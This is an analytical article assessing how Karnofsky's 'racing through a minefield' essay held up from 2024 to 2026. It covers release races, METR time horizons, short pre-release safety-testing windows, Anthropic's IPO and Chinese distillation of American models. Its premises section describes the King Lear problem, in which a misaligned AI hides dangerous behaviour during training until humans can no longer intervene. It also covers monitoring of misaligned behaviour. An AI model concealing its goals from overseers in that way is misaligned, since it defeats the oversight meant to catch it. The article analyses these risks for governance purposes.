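# How the "racing through a minefield" picture of AI development held up, 2024–2026

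## What the 2022 essay claimed and how it can be tested

Holden Karnofsky's essay *Racing through a minefield*, published on his blog Cold Takes on 22 December 2022, compares companies and governments developing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to racers crossing a minefield. Each hopes to be ahead of the others, but any racer who moves too quickly can step on a mine. A single mine can endanger everyone on the field, including those treading carefully.

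The racers are frontier developers, the companies or state projects that build the most capable AI models of their time, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The explosion stands for a catastrophe caused by misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Karnofsky thought a capable enough misaligned system could defeat humanity. He wanted to work out how a developer should deal with that risk and with competitors who worry less about it. He made few outright predictions, but several of his expectations are definite enough to compare with what companies and governments later did.

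### Karnofsky's background and interests

Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, and then Open Philanthropy, which has been one of the largest funders of AI risk reduction since 2015, according to the Carnegie Endowment's profile page *Holden Karnofsky*. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic. He sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021 and joined Anthropic's staff in January 2025, according to Mathews and Goldman's *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband* (2025). In between, he spent time at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank.

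At Anthropic, Karnofsky works on the company's safety framework, a published policy on testing for dangerous capabilities and on the safeguards those capabilities require. Anthropic (2026) describes this framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as voluntary. Karnofsky led the development of its third version, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. He therefore contributed to some of the events that people now use to judge his essay.

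He also has money at stake in Anthropic. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, puts the holding of his wife, Daniela Amodei, at about 241 million shares, worth $14.2 billion at the price of Anthropic's last private funding round. That count includes about 264,500 options and stock units that belong to him. The founders have promised to give away most of their wealth.

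Karnofsky acknowledged his conflict of interest in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, his April 2024 announcement, writing that it "isn't going away". One reader replied that Karnofsky might be among the ten people who would lose the most money if AI development paused. He answered that the world would pause AI development if the decision were his, and that almost everything he advocated would, if anything, reduce the value of the shares. Readers can accept that answer and still take particular care with the idea that cautious developers must stay in the race, because the same idea justifies building a company like Anthropic.

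### The deployment problem

Karnofsky wrote about the deployment problem, the question of what a developer should do when both rushing and waiting could lead to catastrophe. The developer may release a misaligned system if it rushes, or lose the lead to somebody less careful if it waits. Even a developer whose own systems are powerful and safe has to decide what to do about everyone else's.

He took three premises from his earlier writing:

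- Transformative AI soon. At some point this century, developers could build systems that automate everything humans do to advance science and technology.
- Misalignment risk. Such systems could well end up with dangerous goals of their own, and making them safe could take significant extra effort.
- Ambiguity. Developers may be unable to tell whether a system is dangerous. When they penalise bad behaviour in training, they may teach the system to hide it until humans can no longer intervene. Karnofsky named this the King Lear problem: people who watch how someone behaves without power over them learn little about how that person will behave with it.

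The argument depends heavily on the premise that test results are ambiguous. If tests gave clear answers, frightened developers could show their rivals evidence of danger, and reassured ones could proceed. Without clear answers, a developer can spend a long time in a grey zone, unable to show that a model's risk is either low or high, while commercial pressure continues.

Karnofsky then divided actors into cautious ones, who take the risk of misaligned AI very seriously, and incautious ones, who do not. Governments can fall into either group. He hoped that at any given moment the cautious actors together would have the power to contain the incautious ones, either by stopping them from deploying misaligned AI or by stopping such AI from causing a catastrophe. He thought cautious actors might need powerful AI of their own to do this, so they could move too slowly as well as too fast. If they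 gave up AI development entirely, he thought, incautious actors would probably end up with the stronger systems.

The obvious weakness is that any developer can claim to be the cautious one. Karnofsky acknowledged this in a footnote, warning that a company could easily persuade itself that its systems were safer than other people's and that it should go ahead. He gave no test for telling cautious developers from incautious ones.

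### Six kinds of action

Karnofsky described six kinds of action that cautious actors might take, and stressed that ordinary market incentives would not produce many of them.

Alignment work is the technical effort to make AI systems behave as intended. Developers might build limited systems that lack ambitious aims, use some AI systems to supervise others, or examine a model's internal workings instead of relying on its behaviour. Karnofsky warned that making a system safe enough to sell could take much less work, and a different kind of work, than making it robustly safe. A well-meaning company could therefore do plenty of safety work for its customers without reducing the catastrophic risk.

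Threat assessment means measuring the danger and demonstrating it to others. Watching AI systems in everyday use might not reveal much, so researchers might train models to show dangerous patterns, or build AI systems to audit other AI systems. Proof of high risk could persuade many developers to slow down. Karnofsky also saw value in proof of low risk, because it would let cautious developers move ahead with more confidence.

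Karnofsky illustrated the problem of avoiding races with two companies that would each love to go slowly but fear that the other will not. They might strike a deal, from sharing safety information to merging, though they would have to design it around antitrust law. Since September 2026, people in the field have used "pacing" to mean deliberately slowing frontier development without stopping it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from Anthropic's stock-market prospectus that the company will not do this alone. But in a July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky denied that the race is mainly a coordination problem, arguing that too many participants do not want to slow down.

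Karnofsky favored selective information sharing because some knowledge helps everyone and some helps the wrong people. He wanted developers to spread safety techniques widely, show demonstrations of powerful systems only to some audiences, and keep model weights secret. Weights are the numerical parameters that training produces, and whoever has them can run a copy of the model fairly cheaply. He worried mostly about theft, including theft by states, and about impressive results spurring rivals on. Information can also spread without theft. Some developers release open weights, which anyone may download, run and modify, and a rival can use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

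His plan for global monitoring began with people developing reasonable tests for dangerous AI. The leading companies would then publicly promise not to build or deploy systems that failed them. Newer companies would feel soft pressure to promise the same, because refusing would put off employees and investors. Governments would then write similar principles into regulation and enforceable treaties, and finally they would watch for dangerous projects, at home and abroad, and stop them. The methods he had in mind for this last step ranged from threats of sanctions to cyberwarfare and military attack. His example of a corporate promise was Google's 2018 statement that it would not design or deploy AI for weapons. He thought even employees who wanted to go back on such a promise would find it hard.

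Later safety frameworks gave these promises a more exact form:

- An if-then commitment is a promise that if a model reaches a stated capability, stated safeguards will be in place.
- A pause commitment is a promise to stop training or deployment when the required safeguards are not ready.
- An escape clause lets a company relax its safeguards if rivals do not adopt similar ones.

Defensive deployment, the last of the six, means using powerful AI, once it is judged safe enough, to reduce the dangers from other AI systems. Karnofsky asked developers to hold a system back until it was unlikely to cause a catastrophe and then deploy it urgently. Safe AI could find and patch security holes before a misaligned system exploited them. If safe systems were in wide use, a misaligned one would also have more trouble making money or gaining allies.

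### Magma and the three phases

Karnofsky set out the same ideas at greater length in a companion post. He called it a "nearcast", meaning that it assumes the key events happen soon, in a world otherwise much like the present one, and asks what people should do. The post uses two imaginary organizations. Magma is a major AI company with good reason to think it can build transformative AI within a year. The International AI Agency (IAIA), which could be anything from a private nonprofit to a treaty-backed body, tracks such projects and acts to censure or shut down the dangerous ones.

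In phase 1, nobody yet has AI that is both transformative and reliably aligned. Magma works mainly on alignment, tightens its security, looks for deals with other companies and publishes evidence about the risk. IAIA monitors developers and presses them to take similar care. Phase 2 begins once Magma has a powerful, aligned system, but less cautious developers might still deploy dangerous ones. Magma uses its system for defence and further alignment research, and keeps improving it so that safe AI stays ahead. Phase 3 begins when there is very little risk of anyone deploying misaligned AI. The main worry then is that people will use obedient AI to seize power or do other harm.

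Karnofsky listed several ways phase 2 could go wrong. Alignment methods might stop working as systems grow more capable. Attack might be so much easier than defence that a few dangerous systems could do catastrophic damage even if most systems were safe. Incautious developers might spend more and pull ahead. In those cases, he thought IAIA might have to urge governments to suppress AI development, by force if necessary.

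The scenario makes two optimistic assumptions. Karnofsky assumed that Magma and IAIA both act well and trust each other, though he said real relations could be much less friendly. He also gave Magma a lead of between six months and two years to take special precautions before anyone else was likely to deploy a comparable system. Much of what he recommended to Magma takes time, and a company with rivals a few weeks behind has very little.

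### What 10% more effort would mean

Karnofsky found the situation "pretty nerve-wracking" even if alignment turns out to be relatively easy, so that a project needs only about 10% more effort to make powerful AI safe than to make it dangerous. His concern was that so many different players might try to build systems without putting in the extra 10%.

That extra effort is an example of a safety tax, which is the time, money or performance a developer loses by adopting safety measures. If the tax consists entirely of added time, a 12-month project takes about 1.2 months longer. Magma, with a lead of at least six months, can absorb that delay and stay in front, but a developer with a one-month lead drops to second place.

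The number of developers matters so much because each additional one raises the chance that at least one skips the safety work. If each of *n* developers independently skips it with probability *p*, that chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* = 0.2, it is 67% for five developers and 89% for ten. To bring the figure for ten developers down to 10%, each would have to skip the work with a probability of only about 1%. The 10% is Karnofsky's figure, and the rest of the calculation is illustrative.

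The independence assumption leaves out the fact that real developers watch one another. If all five companies always made the same choice, the chance of at least one skipping would fall to 20%, but every failure would then involve five unsafe projects. If instead exactly one company always skipped, perhaps because its rivals' restraint gave it an opening, the chance would be 100%, even though each company would still have a one-in-five chance of being the one that skipped.

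The value of *p* can also change. It probably rises when a competitor is close behind, and falls when somebody publishes a cheap safety method or a government makes the work compulsory. Most of Karnofsky's six actions are attempts to lower *p* or *n*. The calculation covers only whether a developer skips the work, not whether catastrophe follows. That developer might still get a harmless system by luck, or others might contain a dangerous one.

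### Eight claims

The essay yields eight claims that somebody could check against events.

1. Many developers will race despite the risk. Karnofsky expected the money and power on offer to draw people forward, perhaps even people who believed they were endangering the world. The evidence lies in release dates and spending, read alongside what the same leaders had said about the danger.
2. The danger will be hard to measure. He would be wrong if tests came to give answers that companies and their critics both accepted, whether the news was good or bad.
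3. Companies will find public commitments hard to break. A company that keeps an expensive promise is evidence for this, and a company that drops one at little cost is evidence against it. A promise that nobody has yet had a reason to break tells us nothing.
4. Those commitments will put soft pressure on newcomers. Late entrants should adopt similar policies, and those that refuse should have some trouble hiring staff or raising money.
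5. The same principles will pass into law and then into treaties. Here one can compare the text of statutes with the company policies that came before them.
6. Cautious actors must stay at the frontier to have influence. The test is whether they changed what others did by means that only a frontier developer has, and whether outsiders managed as much without building models. Karnofsky has also argued that a careful company could keep its own push on the race small by never releasing anything more advanced than its rivals already had. Release dates and test scores can settle whether one did.
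7. Cautious actors will use safe AI for defence. They have to put the system to defensive use, and the system has to be safe enough to justify it.
8. Unusual steps to avoid a race will depend on whether leaders understand the risk. Leaders who plainly understood it and raced anyway would show that understanding is not enough.

Only the claims about racing and measurement are ordinary forecasts. Karnofsky expected many people to want to race, and he thought the danger could easily be hard to see. The claims about newcomers, law and defence are hopes. He offered the path from company promises to treaties as "one vision" of how monitoring might come about, and he wrote that the world was very far from having decision-makers who understood the risks and were ready to act on them. If those hopes failed, that does not mean he predicted wrongly.

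The claim about public commitments is harder to classify because it belongs to the hopeful sequence, but Karnofsky stated it flatly as a fact about how companies behave, so events can contradict it. The claims about staying at the frontier and about leaders' understanding are causal claims that one thing will not happen without another. Karnofsky qualified almost everything else in the essay with "could" or "might", and a single contrary case does not refute such a statement.

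People who reject the premises can use most of this list too. Someone who thinks misalignment is a remote worry can still check whether companies kept their promises, or whether governments wrote those promises into law.

### The missing comparison

The claim about staying at the frontier matters most for judging the cautious companies, but it is the hardest to test because nobody can observe how the same years would have gone without them. If a rival adopted a safety policy after Anthropic did, it may have been copying Anthropic or responding to regulators, customers or its own staff. A rival that launched early in response to an Anthropic release might have made the same launch a month later in response to another competitor.

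Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation whose largest donor is the foundation he used to run, that if everyone who thinks as he does stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow slightly and the remaining companies would take the investment and much of the talent. He would welcome a slower pace in itself but thought the overall result would be bad. This is a guess, since no one can observe that world. His years as a funder, board member and employee inform it, but his marriage and his job also give him reasons to favour it. Critics of Anthropic make the opposite guess, that by competing at the frontier the company encourages everyone to race, which cancels some or all of the good its research does.

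The answer also depends on when the cautious people leave. Rob Wiblin, who conducted the interview, pointed out that in 2019 or 2021 there were only a few serious developers, all with leaders who were fairly anxious about the technology. Restraint by one might then have influenced the others. Karnofsky partly agreed. He thought a withdrawal ten years earlier would have caused a larger but still moderate delay, and he doubted that people would have done much with the extra time. His estimate for 2025 is therefore an argument against Anthropic stopping now, but a much weaker argument that its founders were right to start the company in 2021, when fewer competitors could have taken their place.

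Without that comparison, a test has to rely on weaker evidence, such as the order of events and the reasons decision-makers gave at the time, especially in documents they did not write for the public. The most useful cases are those in which one developer held back or accepted a disadvantage and its rivals had to choose a response. This evidence can rule out influence more easily than it can prove it. If no rival adopted a safety measure, it did not spread, but even if every rival adopted it, they might have done so without any help from the company that tried it first.

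## The release race among the leading American companies

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and its next flagship, GPT-4o, 14 months later, with only an updated GPT-4 in between. From GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 to GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, the company moved up five version numbers, an average of one every 52 days. GPT-5.6 followed in July and GPT-6 Astra by early September.

Anthropic kept a similar pace. It released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025 and at least five more Opus models over about the next ten months. The change is harder to see at Google and at xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Google took 21 months to go from Gemini 1.5 Pro to Gemini 3, then reached Gemini 4 within another year. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and had reached only Grok 4.3 by May 2026.

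Companies choose their own version numbers, so a shorter gap between versions may only mean smaller updates. But Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, said in July 2026 that the company was training models at a much faster cadence and that release cycles had "come down greatly in turn", Gizmodo reported.

There is also direct evidence that one company's release changed another's plans. In December 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. Google's Gemini 3 had just beaten OpenAI's model on independent benchmarks, and Anthropic's Claude was gaining ground, according to *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development*. Around the same time, OpenAI researchers who did not work on language models often had trouble getting enough computing power to test their ideas.

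By the following summer, OpenAI's Sol and Anthropic's Fable were far ahead of the next-best models, according to Wharton School professor Ethan Mollick, whom Platformer cited in *OpenAI's big launch*.

### How fast capabilities grew

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks the model can complete with a 50% success rate. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works on them.

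METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures a model's time horizon. METR pays professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve relating the human time to the model's chance of success. The horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

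In November 2026 METR found that models' time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). METR's older tasks could not give reliable results above 16 hours.

The doubling time used to be much longer. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Horizons grow a little more than threefold in a year if they double every 210 days, and tenfold if they double every 3.6 months. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks along the way.

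The trend in AI time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

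A more serious objection is that the tasks are tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published on AI use inside their own companies. For tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. METR also found weaknesses in the models' judgement. When it asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The fast doubling is good evidence about work with checkable answers but much weaker evidence about research as a whole.

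Faster progress doesn't prove that competition is driving it. METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). It estimated that AI doing research probably accounted for most of the increase. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises these findings (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). A company with no rivals would also get some of that acceleration. When companies do have rivals, the acceleration makes the lead more valuable, because the developer with the best models can use them to build the next ones.

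### Time for safety testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety-testing its models from months to days (Semafor, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025). The newspaper's sources were eight OpenAI staff and outside testers. According to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025), they said OpenAI made the change to keep its competitive edge, including over open-weight developers such as China's DeepSeek. By comparison, GPT-4 had gone through about six months of review.

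A former technical employee also objected that OpenAI was testing checkpoints, versions of a model that it then develops further. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, The Decoder reported.

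Companies usually publish their test results in a system card, the document released with a new model. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in 2025 without a technical safety report, according to the wiki page *Lab Behavior & Industry*. It also chose not to repeat its safety tests on the version of GPT-5 that uses extra computing power to reason in parallel, because it considered the ordinary version's results a close enough guide.

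System cards and evaluators' reports sometimes state how long outsiders had with a model before release. The table gives a selection of these figures from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* by miclchen, who collected them with the help of an AI model and checked some by hand. UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute, and SecureBio tests models for biological risks.

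| Model | Release | Outside evaluator | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | about a week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| OpenAI o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days to 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | less than a week |
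| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

These figures do not show a steady decline in testing time. METR had only six days with o1-preview in 2024 but three weeks with GPT-5 a year later, the longest period in the table. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) called the GPT-5 evaluation "a big step forward", partly because OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about whether the results could be misleading. The table is incomplete, since companies often do not disclose how long outsiders had.

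Still, nearly all the windows are short by the evaluators' own standards. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most serious risks, and only GPT-5's window came close. METR needs one to two weeks just to measure a time horizon, so three working days would not be enough. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that limited time and access make evaluators more likely to miss a dangerous capability, but acknowledges that longer tests could interfere with release schedules.

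Twenty business days of outside testing is four weeks, about half the gap between releases at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. Longer tests would delay each release by up to a few weeks, which is a real disadvantage when a rival releases something new every two months. They need not halve the pace of releases, though, because a company could train its next model while outsiders test the current one.

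In at least two cases, evaluators could not complete their assessments. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought Anthropic was right to release the model but that its evaluation process was breaking down. UK AISI could not verify that the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards worked, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said its own testing had confirmed that they did.

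In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) says the decision caused concern inside the institute and the British government. Only two months earlier, Anthropic had published UK AISI's cybersecurity tests of Claude Opus 5.

OpenAI maintains that it has not cut corners. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the company ran its full set of pre-release safety tests on the model and collected feedback from nearly 200 early users. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI chose to add monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever customers have the model use tools, even though it was in the middle of the race and the monitoring came at what it called "significant compute cost". Gizmodo was scathing about the turnover among OpenAI's safety leaders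 but noted that there was no direct evidence of the company trimming safety procedures to release products faster.

Outside testers usually get less time than they need, and the people who described the change at OpenAI blamed competition. It is much less clear whether the companies do less safety work overall, because automated tests can cover a lot in a few days and monitoring after release may catch problems that a longer test would have missed.

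### Anthropic's public offering

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 in the largest initial public offering on record. It offered 980 million shares at $83 each, about $81 billion in all, and ended the first day worth roughly $1.75 trillion, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Based on Lichtenberg's figures for the founders' holdings, the offer price was about 40% above that of the last private round.

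Anthropic's share structure gives the new shareholders almost no control, so they cannot vote for faster releases, but they can sell. A falling share price makes it more expensive to raise money for computing power and makes shares less attractive as pay for researchers whom rivals also want to hire. Thomas Terrats reported in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026) that the shares fell below the offer price within a week, though they recovered strongly afterwards. If Anthropic delays a model for safety reasons, its investors will now react publicly within hours.

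OpenAI is preparing for its own initial public offering. Its co-founder Greg Brockman has been rebuilding the company's leadership, hoping to overtake Anthropic among business customers, a source told Axios (*OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, 2026).

### Whether a cautious company speeds up the race

Some critics argue that Anthropic encourages everyone to race by attracting investment and talent to the field and by giving other companies a reason to hurry each time it releases a strong model. Many of Anthropic's early supporters expected it to avoid this by staying close behind the leaders without pushing capabilities forward, much as Karnofsky had suggested a careful company could.

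Anthropic did stay behind for a while, at least by METR's measure. Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, had a time horizon of about four minutes, the same as GPT-4, which was a year older. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest horizon of any model METR had measured, roughly 14 and a half hours, though METR corrected an error in its method the following month. By then Anthropic was clearly no longer a follower, contrary to what its early supporters had expected. However, a company is less bound by its supporters' hopes than by a written commitment.

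It is harder to show that Anthropic's success made others go faster. OpenAI declared its code red just after Google released Gemini 3, and it would probably have reacted to Gemini 3 even if Anthropic had never existed. But by August 2026, Anthropic was the company Brockman wanted to beat, so the critics' argument was stronger than in 2024, when Claude was less of a threat.

In the July 2025 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky defended Anthropic's part in the race by arguing that too many of the other companies don't want to slow down. He accepted that joining a race is wrong, like littering, when everybody would prefer to go slowly, but he denied that AI companies are in that situation. He said that if Anthropic withdrew, its rivals would be delighted at their improved chances and would find recruiting easier, so he expected only a slight slowdown if the careful people left. His household's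 stake in Anthropic was worth about $20 billion at the offer price.

As Anthropic does better, it becomes harder to believe that its absence would change so little. When Karnofsky gave the interview, his host counted Anthropic among perhaps five top players. A year later, Mollick counted it as one of two. If it had shut down then, the frontier would still have lost little at first, since OpenAI had a model of similar quality. The larger effect would have come later, because OpenAI would have lost its closest competitor and with it a strong reason to release something every two months. Google and others might have filled the gap, as Karnofsky expects, but in July 2026 they were some way behind.

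His argument also requires the careful people to achieve something by staying. He described three ways a frontier company can help: developing cheap safety measures that others copy, making responsibility an advantage in recruiting so that rivals compete on it, and informing the world about what its models can do. Outside testing shows little sign that companies are competing to be responsible. OpenAI gave METR three weeks with GPT-5, and six months later Anthropic gave UK AISI three working days with Opus 4.6. The two evaluators were running different tests, but such a short period would be a poor example for rivals to follow.

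Anthropic has done better at informing the world. When METR studied Anthropic's research, the company gave it internal data on training and unreleased models, along with forecasts and interviews with staff. That access led to the finding that progress had roughly doubled in speed, which no outsider could have established from public models alone. But Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a respectable reason for a cautious company to give, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead could give the same one.

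## DeepSeek and the spread of open-weight models

When Anthropic redacted METR's report to avoid helping other developers, it relied on the idea, from Karnofsky's essay, that careful developers can hold back less careful ones by choosing what to share. By then DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had built models nearly as capable as the best American ones without anyone choosing to help it.

DeepSeek, which grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, released a general-purpose model called DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. DeepSeek published the weights of both for anyone to download, along with papers on how it built the models.

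On benchmarks, V3 matched OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and R1 reasoned about as well as OpenAI's o1, according to *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models. V3 came out seven months after GPT-4o, and R1 came out only four months after OpenAI's preview of o1.

The DeepSeek case tests Karnofsky's hopes that newcomers would feel soft pressure to regulate themselves and that selective information sharing would keep incautious developers from catching up. Whether DeepSeek is incautious is a separate question that can't be settled from its nationality alone.

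### What the $5.6 million covered

Press reports in January 2025 often said DeepSeek had built its model for less than $6 million. The figure comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which multiplies the hours DeepSeek's chips spent on training by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

| Stage of training | Chip hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens of text | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
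| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

This figure is the cost of one successful training run of V3. DeepSeek said in its report that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries, the cost of buying the 2,048 chips, and the further training that turned V3 into R1.

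The figure is believable for what it covers. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas to predict that a model of V3's design should need about 2.5 million chip hours, close to the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported.

DeepSeek-V3 also cost much less to train than some comparable models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needed 30.84 million GPU hours on better chips and performed no better, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). Most of the saving probably came from a design called mixture of experts, which divides a model into many parts and uses only a few at a time. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token (a word or piece of a word). Llama uses all 405 billion, about 11 times as many, and its training also took about 11 times as many GPU hours.

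### How markets, companies and officials reacted

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, lost nearly $600 billion in market value on 27 January 2025 because investors feared that developers would need fewer chips. President Trump called DeepSeek's success a wake-up call for American industry.

Sam Altman praised R1 and wrote that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. OpenAI staff and testers later said competition from developers such as DeepSeek was one reason the company had cut its safety-testing time. Here a follower's results spurred on the leader, whereas Karnofsky had worried that impressive results from the leaders would spur on incautious developers.

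DeepSeek also changed what OpenAI was willing to publish. Within days of R1's release, Altman said that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open models. In August 2025 the company released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the cost of DeepSeek's V3 model fitted the usual decline in training costs, and that the company's progress made it more important for the United States to restrict chip exports.

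### How DeepSeek caught up

DeepSeek's engineering explains a good part of it. Besides using the mixture of experts, DeepSeek compressed the working memory a model keeps as it reads, trained the model to predict several tokens at a time, and did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to process. Its engineers had a strong reason to economise, since they were using H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with American export rules.

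DeepSeek also built on what others had made public. OpenAI kept o1's full reasoning hidden, but the product showed that a model could improve greatly by reasoning at length. DeepSeek trained R1 largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempted problems in mathematics and programming many times, a program checked the answers, and training made the model more likely to reason in the ways that had led to correct answers. DeepSeek then published the method, so other developers could use it too.

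The most disputed route is distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that it appeals to companies short of chips because they can pay for an expensive answer once and train on it many times. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that the practice had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to improve an Alibaba model.

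Distillation can pass on selected skills but not everything a leading model can do, and it still requires a capable model to start from. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on it too heavily could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing systems. But they also sell those outputs to millions of customers, and they cannot easily tell which customers are collecting training data. Karnofsky worried mainly that somebody would steal a model's weights, which DeepSeek did not need to do. Greater secrecy might have kept rivals from catching up, but the leading companies never really tried it because they would have had to give up much of their business.

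### The American accusations of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The companies were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Stan, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*).

The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), describes a grey market of "transfer stations", intermediaries that pass requests to American models and disguise where they come from. Chinese companies also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. When an American company blocked one route, software switched to another. The agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' strategy and think the Chinese government probably knew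 about it.

The evidence against DeepSeek's first models is weaker than the advisory suggests. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled 12 American models to train V3 and R1. At least eight of the 12, including Claude 3.7, Grok 4 and GPT-5, came out after DeepSeek had released both. DeepSeek could have used those models for the updated versions of V3 and R1 that it released later in 2025, but not to catch up in January. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are also on the list, came out early enough for DeepSeek to have distilled them for the original versions.

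The agencies also call the $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. This is a fair objection to how people used the figure, but it doesn't change the number of chip hours.

The accusation against Moonshot fits the timeline better. The NSA, CISA and FBI say the company used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which it released in July 2026. K3 often identifies itself as Claude when users ask, according to Chris McGuire, a senior fellow interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. This behavior is only suggestive evidence, because the internet now contains a lot of text written by Claude, and any developer might train on it by accident.

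China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on them. A spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, as Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times. This defence does not address the American agencies' objection, which is to companies evading regional restrictions and breaking terms of use. The agencies accept distillation itself as legitimate. McGuire says the leading American companies distil their own models but not one another's.

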